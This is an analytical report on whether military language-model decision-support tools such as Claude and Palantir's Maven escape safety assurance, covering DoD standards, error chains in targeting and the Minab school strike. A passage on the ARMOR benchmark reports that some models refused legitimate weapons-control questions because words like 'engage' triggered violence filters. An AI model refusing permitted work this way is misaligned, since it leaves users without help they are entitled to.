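# Does calling a military language model "decision support" exempt it from safety assurance?

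## What "decision support" and "safety assurance" mean in military use

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a human formally decides. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, compare plans and propose targets. They increasingly build it on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. This report covers large language models, the foundation models that work mainly with text. Officials usually describe these tools as advisory because a person makes the final decision. Critics reply that the tools still need safety assurance, since a wrong answer can get people killed even when the software only advises. Safety assurance is structured evidence, produced before and during use, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated purpose and setting.

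In a hypothetical case, a language model reads several hundred intercepted calls and messages and writes one paragraph for an operations staff. According to the paragraph, the commander of a missile unit sleeps at a certain house. The model has confused two men who share a surname, and the house belongs to the other one. An officer reads the paragraph, sees on a drone feed that a man of about the right age has gone inside, takes legal advice and approves a strike. The weapon performs as its makers promised, and they had to show before anyone fired it that its fuse and guidance were acceptably safe. The dispute is about whether someone should have had to provide the same kind of evidence for the model.

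Parts of this already happen. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN that the US military fed satellite and signals intelligence into contractors' software during the Iran war, and that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets. In March 2026 a source told CBS News for *How the military is using AI in war* that Claude mainly summarised large numbers of intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Neither outlet documented an error like the one in the invented case.

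### What counts as decision support

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support software to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that developers expanded by hand. Developers now train it on data. The paper explains its military use through the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Most decision support helps with the early part of the loop by turning raw sensor data and reports into a coherent picture. Some of it also generates and ranks courses of action for the commander to choose from.

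The label "decision support" covers very different systems. Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing and target recommendation as separate uses with separate problems. They object to arguments about "AI" in general because one type of system may not have the faults of another, and the same objection applies to arguments about "decision support". Palantir's MetaConstellation, which they class as intelligence processing, combines data from satellites, radars, social media posts and intercepted communications, and alerts operators when the data meet conditions the operators set. Palantir says it also answers plain-English questions, including requests for more information on recommendations. A user can ask what is at a site and then what to do about it in the same program. Tucker's June 2026 article *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* describes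 a tool that goes further, using software agents, which are programs that carry out chains of steps by themselves. A commander who picks one of its options still formally makes the decision, so the tool counts as decision support on the usual definition.

In the invented case, the intercepts came from intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). This work feeds the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target through approval and strike to assessing the result. The officer's role makes this a human-in-the-loop arrangement, meaning that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. But the officer's approval applies to the strike. Nobody approved the system's paragraph, which took effect, in the sense that matters here, when the officer read and believed it.

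### Hazard, mishap and "safety-critical"

American military engineers take the terms "hazard," "mishap" and "risk" from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known by its number, MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event in which people are killed or injured, or property or the environment is damaged. A mishap is the event itself, and the death or damage must be unintentional. Risk combines the mishap's severity with its probability. In the invented case, the false paragraph in the officer's file is the hazard, and the killing of the wrong man, along with anyone else in the house, is the mishap.

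A planned strike can still cause a mishap. In a briefing on the standard, the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) explained that the definition of a hazard includes the word "unplanned" to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. Killing the missile commander is not a mishap, because he is the person the crew aimed at. The deaths of neighbours whom nobody knew about are unplanned, even though the strike is planned. The death of the man with the wrong surname also seems unplanned, because the officer meant to kill him only under a false belief about who he was.

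The department has since moved some way towards the wider reading. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that Change 1 to the standard, dated 27 September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm that includes civilian deaths and injuries from military operations during hostilities. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists that change as the current version. But the planners behind it had weapons in mind. Their examples were ways to render a munition safe, abort it after launch or scale its yield, and yield does not apply to text.

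"Safety-critical" describes anything whose failure could end in a mishap in one of the two most severe classes, and a single death is enough for the most severe. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a safety-critical function, whose failure "will directly result" in such a mishap, and a safety-critical item, which is hardware or software that could "potentially contribute" to a hazard of that severity. The summariser fits the definition of a function badly, because an officer stands between its error and the explosion, but it easily fits the definition of an item. However, software becomes a safety-critical item only after analysts determine that it is one, and a programme office that thinks of its summariser as an office aid may never order the analysis. If it does, the amount of testing that follows would depend on the standard's categories for software.

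### Assurance, testing, legal review and the industry's "safety"

Safety assurance often takes the form of a safety case. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), by two sharp critics of the AI industry at the AI Now Institute, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. For the summariser, the top-level claim might be that when a particular staff uses the model on intercepts in a particular language, and checks each named person against a second source, the chance that a false identification reaches an approving officer stays below a stated figure. The evidence would include trials with known errors planted in the material, a count of how many the staff caught, and a record of mistakes after fielding. *A Framework for the Assurance of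 AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines assurance similarly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job within a defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks".

Setting a tolerable failure rate is the hard part. Safety engineers in other fields use safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it has to act, and at the highest, in 0.001% to 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that global governance efforts have not settled on such a tolerance for AI. They also reject average human performance as the benchmark, because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure. That position is contestable, since a commander who has to choose between a model and a tired analyst will want that comparison.

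Operational testing checks whether a system does its job when ordinary users operate it under realistic conditions. It partly overlaps with assurance, since validation, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, means confirming that the system fulfils its purpose in its operating environment without unacceptable risk. But a summariser that saves analysts many hours and gets most reports right could do well in such a test even if one of its few errors merged two people's identities. Testers measuring usefulness would have little reason to trace the possible consequences of those errors.

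In a legal review of a weapon, lawyers examine whether its normal use can comply with the law of armed conflict. A summary of phone calls may well fall outside that review. Other lawyers, the judge advocates who serve in commands, advise on operations. In the invented case, a judge advocate advised the officer but worked from the same false paragraph. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would want to know whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system behind it. On that account, investigators would consider the model after the strike, as part of judging the officer's conduct.

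In *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release on counter-drone weapons reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials treat weapons safety review and legal review as separate obstacles to fielding. The services must not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and lawyers should generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

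The AI industry's "safety" work is the easiest to mistake for assurance, because developers use many of the same words. It mostly concerns whether a model produces harmful outputs, departs from human intentions or has dangerous capabilities. Testers probe the model for bad answers (red-teaming), and developers adjust the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in particular for using a safety case to produce targets, when engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already derived from an accepted level of risk. Their tone is polemical, but the practical point is sound, since a model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still merge the two men. Work closer to the battlefield has a similar limit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark of whether language models avoid the worst, norm-violating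 decisions in a simulated military crisis. It could help a ministry choose a model, but it doesn't measure how often a summary names the wrong man.

Kapusta and colleagues write that the Pentagon has traditionally run its performance testing, safety evaluation, cybersecurity authorisation and ethics reviews in isolation from one another. In their example, a safety board confirms a robot's mechanical reliability without realising that a malicious sensor feed could make it move dangerously. The gap could be wider for an advisory tool, since each office has a reason to think another is responsible for assessing the tool.

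### What officials and vendors have said

US defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave the best-known official statement in spring 2026, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN in a statement that the person who operates an AI tool and that person's superiors are responsible for its lawful use, and that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

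All of these sentences could be true of the invented case. They describe who decides, but not how reliable that person's information must be. They also describe only the present. Bloomberg's reporters had read a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. It describes current practice as "human in the loop" and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

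Vendors set similar limits. According to CBS News, Anthropic's policy for government users allows the Defense Department to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude but requires humans to make any decisions on military targets. OpenAI said that its Pentagon agreement honours three red lines against autonomous lethal weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and high-stakes automated decisions. Both companies' limits allow a model to summarise intercepts for an officer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did raise reliability, but as an argument about fully autonomous weapons.

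Developers sometimes come closer to the premise behind an exemption. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) argues that such models are best understood as support tools that keep accountability and control with the human. It does not conclude that the tools need less scrutiny, and it calls for evaluation that goes beyond accuracy because models may make overconfident errors.

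Hardly anyone explicitly claims that decision support is exempt from safety assurance. Any exemption comes from the scope of the rules. The Pentagon's autonomy directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and Tan (2026) begins *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* by observing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Contractors must follow the military's safety standard when a solicitation or contract calls for it. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for strikes and, as Lyngaas noted, puts no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. A summariser can therefore go without safety assurance under all of these rules, even if no one has argued that it should.

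Guidance that covers more systems tends to be less binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools that process surveillance or improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the department's six tenets for responsible AI are a memo and "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials the auditors surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The ten projects, some at an early stage, are a small sample of more than 300, so the review cannot show that an advisory label caused these problems.

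### The argument for exemption

Put together from these statements and made as strong as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. The model produces only information. It cannot release a weapon, and nothing happens in the world until a person acts on what it wrote.
2. That person is a trained officer with other sources, legal advice and the authority to refuse.
3. Law and policy hold the officer and the chain of command responsible for the strike, whatever tools they used.
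4. Safety assurance is evidence about things that can themselves kill or injure, such as fuses, guidance systems and autopilots.
5. A model that only informs cannot itself cause harm, and therefore needs no safety assurance of its own. Ordinary testing and good training for the officer are enough.

There are reasons beyond convenience for treating decision support differently. Military staffs have always worked from fallible material, and nobody writes a safety case for a junior analyst's memo, a map or a search engine. The words "directly result" in the definition of a safety-critical function also give the argument some support. Assurance takes time, and if a model makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it helps, each month of delay means more deaths. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts hoped more AI would help catch errors, for instance by automatically checking targets against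 public maps.

Critics respond that officers can stop only the errors they can see, so a false but plausible summary can pass their review and kill people, just as a faulty fuse can. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore include decision support systems, along with lethal autonomous weapons, among the systems that developers must assure against established risk thresholds, although they describe AI as a support function and not a weapon.

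## How a language model's output reaches a strike decision

The officer in the invented case could have stopped the strike only by noticing that the model's paragraph had merged two men into one. The intercepts that would have exposed the mistake still existed, but they were several processing steps removed from what the officer saw.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes roughly six steps in American strike planning, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for targeting options. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners then turn the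 database into a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders for units. Language models are used mostly while intelligence staff are building the database, before anyone has proposed a strike.

### From intercept to approval

The material starts as recordings and pictures. Image-recognition software searches satellite and drone footage for vehicles, launchers and buildings. An analyst receives only the frames in which the software found something, with labelled boxes on them, and so cannot tell a missed object from empty ground. A picture from years ago can also be mistaken for one from last week unless somebody checks the date.

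A speech model transcribes an intercepted phone call, and a language model may then translate the text into English. Someone reading the translation can miss a bad line, a joke, or a hesitation over a name that a listener could hear, and usually can't tell when the software chose between two possible words. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used American companies' AI services to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could compare the results with its own targeting systems. An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency about a translation that confused the Arabic word for "payment" with an identical word for the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the error at first.

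The model next summarizes several hundred translated messages, perhaps with reports from other agencies, in one paragraph. Summarizing was Claude's main task in the Iran war, according to the source who spoke to CBS News. The next reader can't see which messages the model used, which it ignored, or how old they were. An analyst might notice that an invented detail seems odd, but omissions are harder to catch. If the model leaves out the one message in which the missile commander tells his brother that he has moved house, the paragraph reads just as well. It is almost as hard to notice that the model has merged two men with the same surname, since both men and the house are real.

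An analyst or a program then turns the paragraph into a candidate target, an entry with a location, a type of facility and a reason for military interest. American forces do much of this in the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir that, according to Defense One, cross-references military intelligence databases with open sources. Qualifications tend to disappear at this point, so "He probably sleeps there on weeknights, going by two calls" becomes a set of coordinates with a label. To the staff who handle it afterwards, the entry looks like thousands of others, some of which are based on years of surveillance.

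Ranking software receives the list and the commander's aims and ranks the entries by priority. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. A commander who receives the top fifty does not see the entries below them, or why a doubtful entry ranked above a solid one. Even without any false statement, a ranking error can move a weak entry up the list, where crews will strike it sooner and staff will have less time to check it.

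Weapon pairing and the civilian-harm estimate both rely on the label in the target's database entry. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials credited Maven with helping to choose weapons in the Iran campaign. If the database listed a school as a barracks, the software would propose a weapon suited to a barracks, and staff would estimate how many civilians were likely to be in a barracks. Even if every calculation were correct, the low estimate would wrongly reassure the lawyer because it assumed the building was a barracks.

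Finally, the commander and the legal adviser receive a package with a picture, a justification, a weapon and an estimate of harm. The parts agree with one another, which can look like corroboration even when they all come from the same two intercepts. In the invented case, the drone feed did add independent information, but "a man of about the right age" fitted both men. Lyngaas concluded that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it. That would mean keeping the package linked to the original recordings and having time to check them.

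### How errors add up

Suppose, as an invented example, that translation, summary, target entry and ranking are each correct 97 percent of the time, and that errors in each step are independent. The chance that all four are correct is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5 percent, so about 115 of every 1,000 targets would carry at least one error.

The assumption of independence has a limited effect on this total. If the errors never fell on the same target, 88 percent of targets would be free of errors, and if they always fell on the same targets, 97 percent would. Independence matters much more for checking, because a later step can expose an earlier mistake only if it uses information that the earlier step did not. Staff who compare a target entry with the summary behind it will find that the two match, even if the summary is wrong.

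Many of the 115 errors would be harmless, such as a misspelled village or a wrong rank. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects any of them. If a reviewer with separate sources caught four out of five, 23 would remain. A reviewer who read only the finished package might catch very few of the plausible errors.

### What tests have measured

Measured accuracy figures for single steps are incomplete, and some are much lower than 97 percent. Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. If one of the 97 percent steps in the illustration is replaced with a 60 percent step, the total drops to about 55 percent. But the Maven figures are old and concern image software, so they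 are weak evidence of how well a current language model summarises a report.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier language models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries and invented answers about nonexistent entities up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, and summarising supplied documents should be easier than recalling facts. The result about nonexistent entities is still worrying for intelligence work, where an analyst may well ask about a person or unit that turns out not to exist.

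*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the later steps. Its 519 multiple-choice questions draw on three American sources: the Defense Department's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on the rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. The team used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn individual rules into 545 draft questions, each with three possible answers, then cut 26, mostly near-duplicates. People checked that the source text supported each answer. The paper groups the questions into 12 categories arranged along Boyd's OODA loop.

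The paper reports testing 21 models, although its results list 20. The best, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 percent across the categories, and the worst, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1 percent. Guessing would score about a third. Refusals were rare, at most nine questions for any model, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined questions on weapons control status, apparently because terms such as "engage" triggered filters against violence.

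The models did better at observing than at orienting and deciding, and this is the finding that bears most on advisory use. They could pick out facts stated in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent. They did worse when they had to weigh competing values, resolve ambiguity or judge proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Johns and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls. They suggest a separate program that checks outputs against doctrine and sends doubtful cases to a person.

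The evidence for that finding is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper does not report scores for each stage of the loop, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its category results also fit the claim poorly. The best models did particularly well on positive identification and weapons control status, which the paper classes as orienting and deciding. Operational moral reasoning, which it classes as observing, was among the weakest categories. The pattern may be real, but performance seems to vary more with the type of rule than with the stage of the decision.

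The test also gives the model the information that is hardest to get. In one sample question, the model is told that a strike will probably kill 15 civilians and that the military advantage is significant, then asked which rule applies. On a real staff, that estimate of 15 would come from the steps described above. Another sample question, about a general's financial disclosure form, has nothing to do with strikes. The models were mostly small or old, partly because the team wanted ones that could run on equipment in the field, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score shows competence on structured questions but is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use.

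### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

Maven began in the 2010s as Project Maven, which Google worked on to help analysts handle large volumes of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to Defense One, the present system's core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a video that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand. By September 2026 the platform was combining more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

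The pace of the campaign depended on AI. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry, using Pentagon data, count 13,000 strikes over 38 days. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours of staff time to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, has also credited AI with cutting hours or days of planning to seconds.

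Accounts of Claude's role conflict. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also says Claude suggested them. Defense One, following Joshi, reports that Claude does not itself recommend targets but is an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and gives the operator a simpler interface. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents whose contents then feed into Maven.

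The narrower accounts are more convincing because they describe particular functions and fit what the CBS source said, whereas "Claude through Maven" treats two programs as one. Maven's data fusion is also older than any language model. But a model could help put a false target on the list without recommending it, if another program acts on information in the model's summary. For safety assurance, whether anyone tested what Claude passed to the other program therefore matters more than which program made the recommendation.

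The agent-based tool announced in June 2026, which aims to offer commanders options within seconds, would shorten the path further. Tucker noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. Agents could also run the automatic map checks that some targeting experts hope for. No staff has time to do these checks by hand at 1,000 targets a day.

Agents would also remove handovers. On the path described above, an analyst can look at the summary before it becomes a target entry, and at the entry before someone pairs it with a weapon. If agents run those steps in sequence, the commander first sees the work as a set of finished options. Staff could still examine the intermediate results if the tool keeps them and someone has more than a few seconds to do so.

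### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. By early March, an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. *UN experts flag two US strikes in Iran over possible war crimes* (Mint, 2026) reports that the mission also found the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

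Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to at least 175. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which Lyngaas's article reports as the number of children and Mint's as the total, most of them children. Mint's version fits the other counts better. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, as does a letter from members of Congress, dated 8 October and released by Rep. Crow's office (2026), which puts the number of children at 120. Airwars, a research group that documents victims by name and age, counts more than 100 schoolchildren in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

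The error started in the records. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

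Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times, on condition of anonymity, that planners had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not know why the staff expected this.

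Other checks were missing or uncertain. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though a review was not mandatory and might not have flagged a problem. Commanders can also order target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but according to The Decoder it was unclear whether Central Command had done so. Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have sent anything odd for automated comparison of old and new images. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

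No published finding shows that an AI model misidentified the school, and the false classification was years older than the war. Albergotti's sources, cited in March, blamed the people who compiled the target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. Officials later said that Maven had recommended the site and that staff had trusted it to catch what they had missed. Neither the recommendation nor that trust means that software decided on the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same distinction, and David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call.

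Claude's involvement is even less certain. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used it in the strike. The Los Angeles Times account concerns Maven, and the New York Times reported in March only that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame.

The UN mission's account of the intelligence differs from the Pentagon officials' account. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the US had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. Both accounts could be true, since a report that a commander was at the site would be easier to believe if the site was already listed as a military base. If the mission is right, the case closely resembles the invented one, though there is no evidence that a language model wrote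 the report about the commander. The mission called the attack reckless and a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the legal reasoning.

Congress has pressed the Pentagon for its own findings without success. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds*, 2026). By mid-October, officials intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, and draft defence bills in both chambers contained language to force its release (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, 2026). On 22 November, a Russian regional site's digest of reporting by The Atlantic still described the causes as undisclosed (72news.ru, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской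 Аравии*, 2026). The detailed account of Maven's role therefore rests on anonymous officials, and the final report could change it.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with that work said it had already caught some anomalies. Some staff at Central Command had assumed before the war that Maven could already do this. A safety case for the tool would have had to state whether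 it could, and testers could have checked by planting a few outdated records in a trial run.

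## Which weapons rules apply to advisory tools

Whether anyone had to run such a trial on Maven depends on which rules covered it. Most rules begin with a scope clause, which lists what they cover and often some exclusions. If a tool falls outside that scope, the rule's requirements don't apply to the people who build and field it, however much harm the tool could do. Every rule needs such a limit, because otherwise a rule about missiles would also apply to the trucks that carry their spare parts.

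ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a Pentagon counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. A passive sensor may listen for a drone's radio signals or engine noise. If it mistakes a crop duster for a drone, a crew who trust it may shoot down the plane and its pilot. The exemption makes legal sense because the sensor itself does nothing to anyone that lawyers could review. Someone still needs to know how often the sensor is wrong, which a legal review would not have measured.

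### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in January 2023 to replace the original 2012 version. It covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes seven categories, including unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

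The directive refers readers to the department's dictionary for a definition of "weapon system", which is roughly one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to operate self-sufficiently. That easily covers a missile with its launcher and radar, but it doesn't cover a program that summarises intercepts at a headquarters, because the missile works without the program.

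Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire, as long as the operator still controls which targets are selected.

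The testing duties apply to both. The services must check the hardware and software rigorously, then test the system under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. They must follow MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's data sources. After fielding, the services must watch for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

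Autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders can't tell how reviewers have handled doubtful cases.

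Under these rules, a weapon whose crew chooses every target needs no senior review, but it still needs testing, safety engineering and monitoring. The directive does not exempt weapons on the ground that a human makes the decision, although officials who defend targeting software usually point to that decision. The summariser in the invented case falls outside the directive because it is not part of a weapon, not because an officer approves the strike.

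Officials have also overstated how much human control Directive 3000.09 guarantees. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets.

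The directive's purpose is broader than its scope. Its guidelines aim to reduce "unintended engagements", which include force used against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. It also lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. The killing of the man with the wrong surname fits both descriptions fairly well. But only those responsible for the weapon have to produce evidence, and the weapon worked as it should have.

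### When software feeds a weapon's fire control

Decision support is hardest to distinguish from part of a weapon when software sends its results straight into fire control, the equipment that aims a weapon and tells it when to fire. For example, a program might find vehicles in drone video for a rocket launcher crew. At first it shows its results on a screen at headquarters, and an officer who agrees with one reads the coordinates to the crew over the radio. On the usual reading of the directive, the program is decision support and isn't covered.

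Engineers then add a data link, so the vehicles appear on the launcher's own display, where a crew member selects one and fires. The Department of Defense lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, so if the program is part of the launcher's system, all the testing duties apply to it. The program's managers could object that it is a separate product and that the launcher still accepts targets by hand. That objection would fail if the launcher had no other way to receive targets, because the program would then be equipment that the weapon needs. The data link, and perhaps how the system's boundary was drawn, has changed the program's legal position, although its code and error rate are the same as before.

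Now suppose the crew tells the launcher to hit every tank of a certain model that the program finds in a valley over the next hour. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The crew has therefore not selected the targets, which makes the launcher an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review before development and again before fielding.

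The launcher remains semi-autonomous even if the crew approves every vehicle on the display within two seconds. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement and sets no minimum for what the operator must know about the target. The closest it comes is requiring interfaces that let operators make informed and appropriate decisions.

A language model can come earlier in the same chain. In the invented case, suppose the officer's approval automatically loads the coordinates of the house into a missile. The loading software arguably belongs to the weapon, while the summariser still looks like a separate tool. A lawyer could argue that the summariser's paragraph is one of the weapon's data sources, which the relevant staff must be able to audit. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, somebody would have to be able to trace the paragraph back to the intercepts,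 which still distinguish the two men. The program office could reply that only the coordinates are the data source, and the directive does not settle the point.

Official descriptions of new tools often follow the directive's wording closely. In June, the Pentagon promised that its agent-based tool would not autonomously select or strike targets, which is nearly a negation of the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. That promise explains why the tool needs no senior review. Whether the testing duties apply would depend on whether a chosen option is passed to a weapon, which the promise doesn't cover.

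### Two proposals for changing the directive

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this gap rests on a flawed assumption. According to the memo, advisory systems have received little policy scrutiny because they are presumed to preserve human judgment, shaping the use of force but leaving its execution to people. The memo argues that the software structures the decision before any human is involved, and that time pressure makes its recommendations hard to verify. It states that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. That is correct for software at a headquarters but too broad for software inside a weapon that points out targets to its crew.

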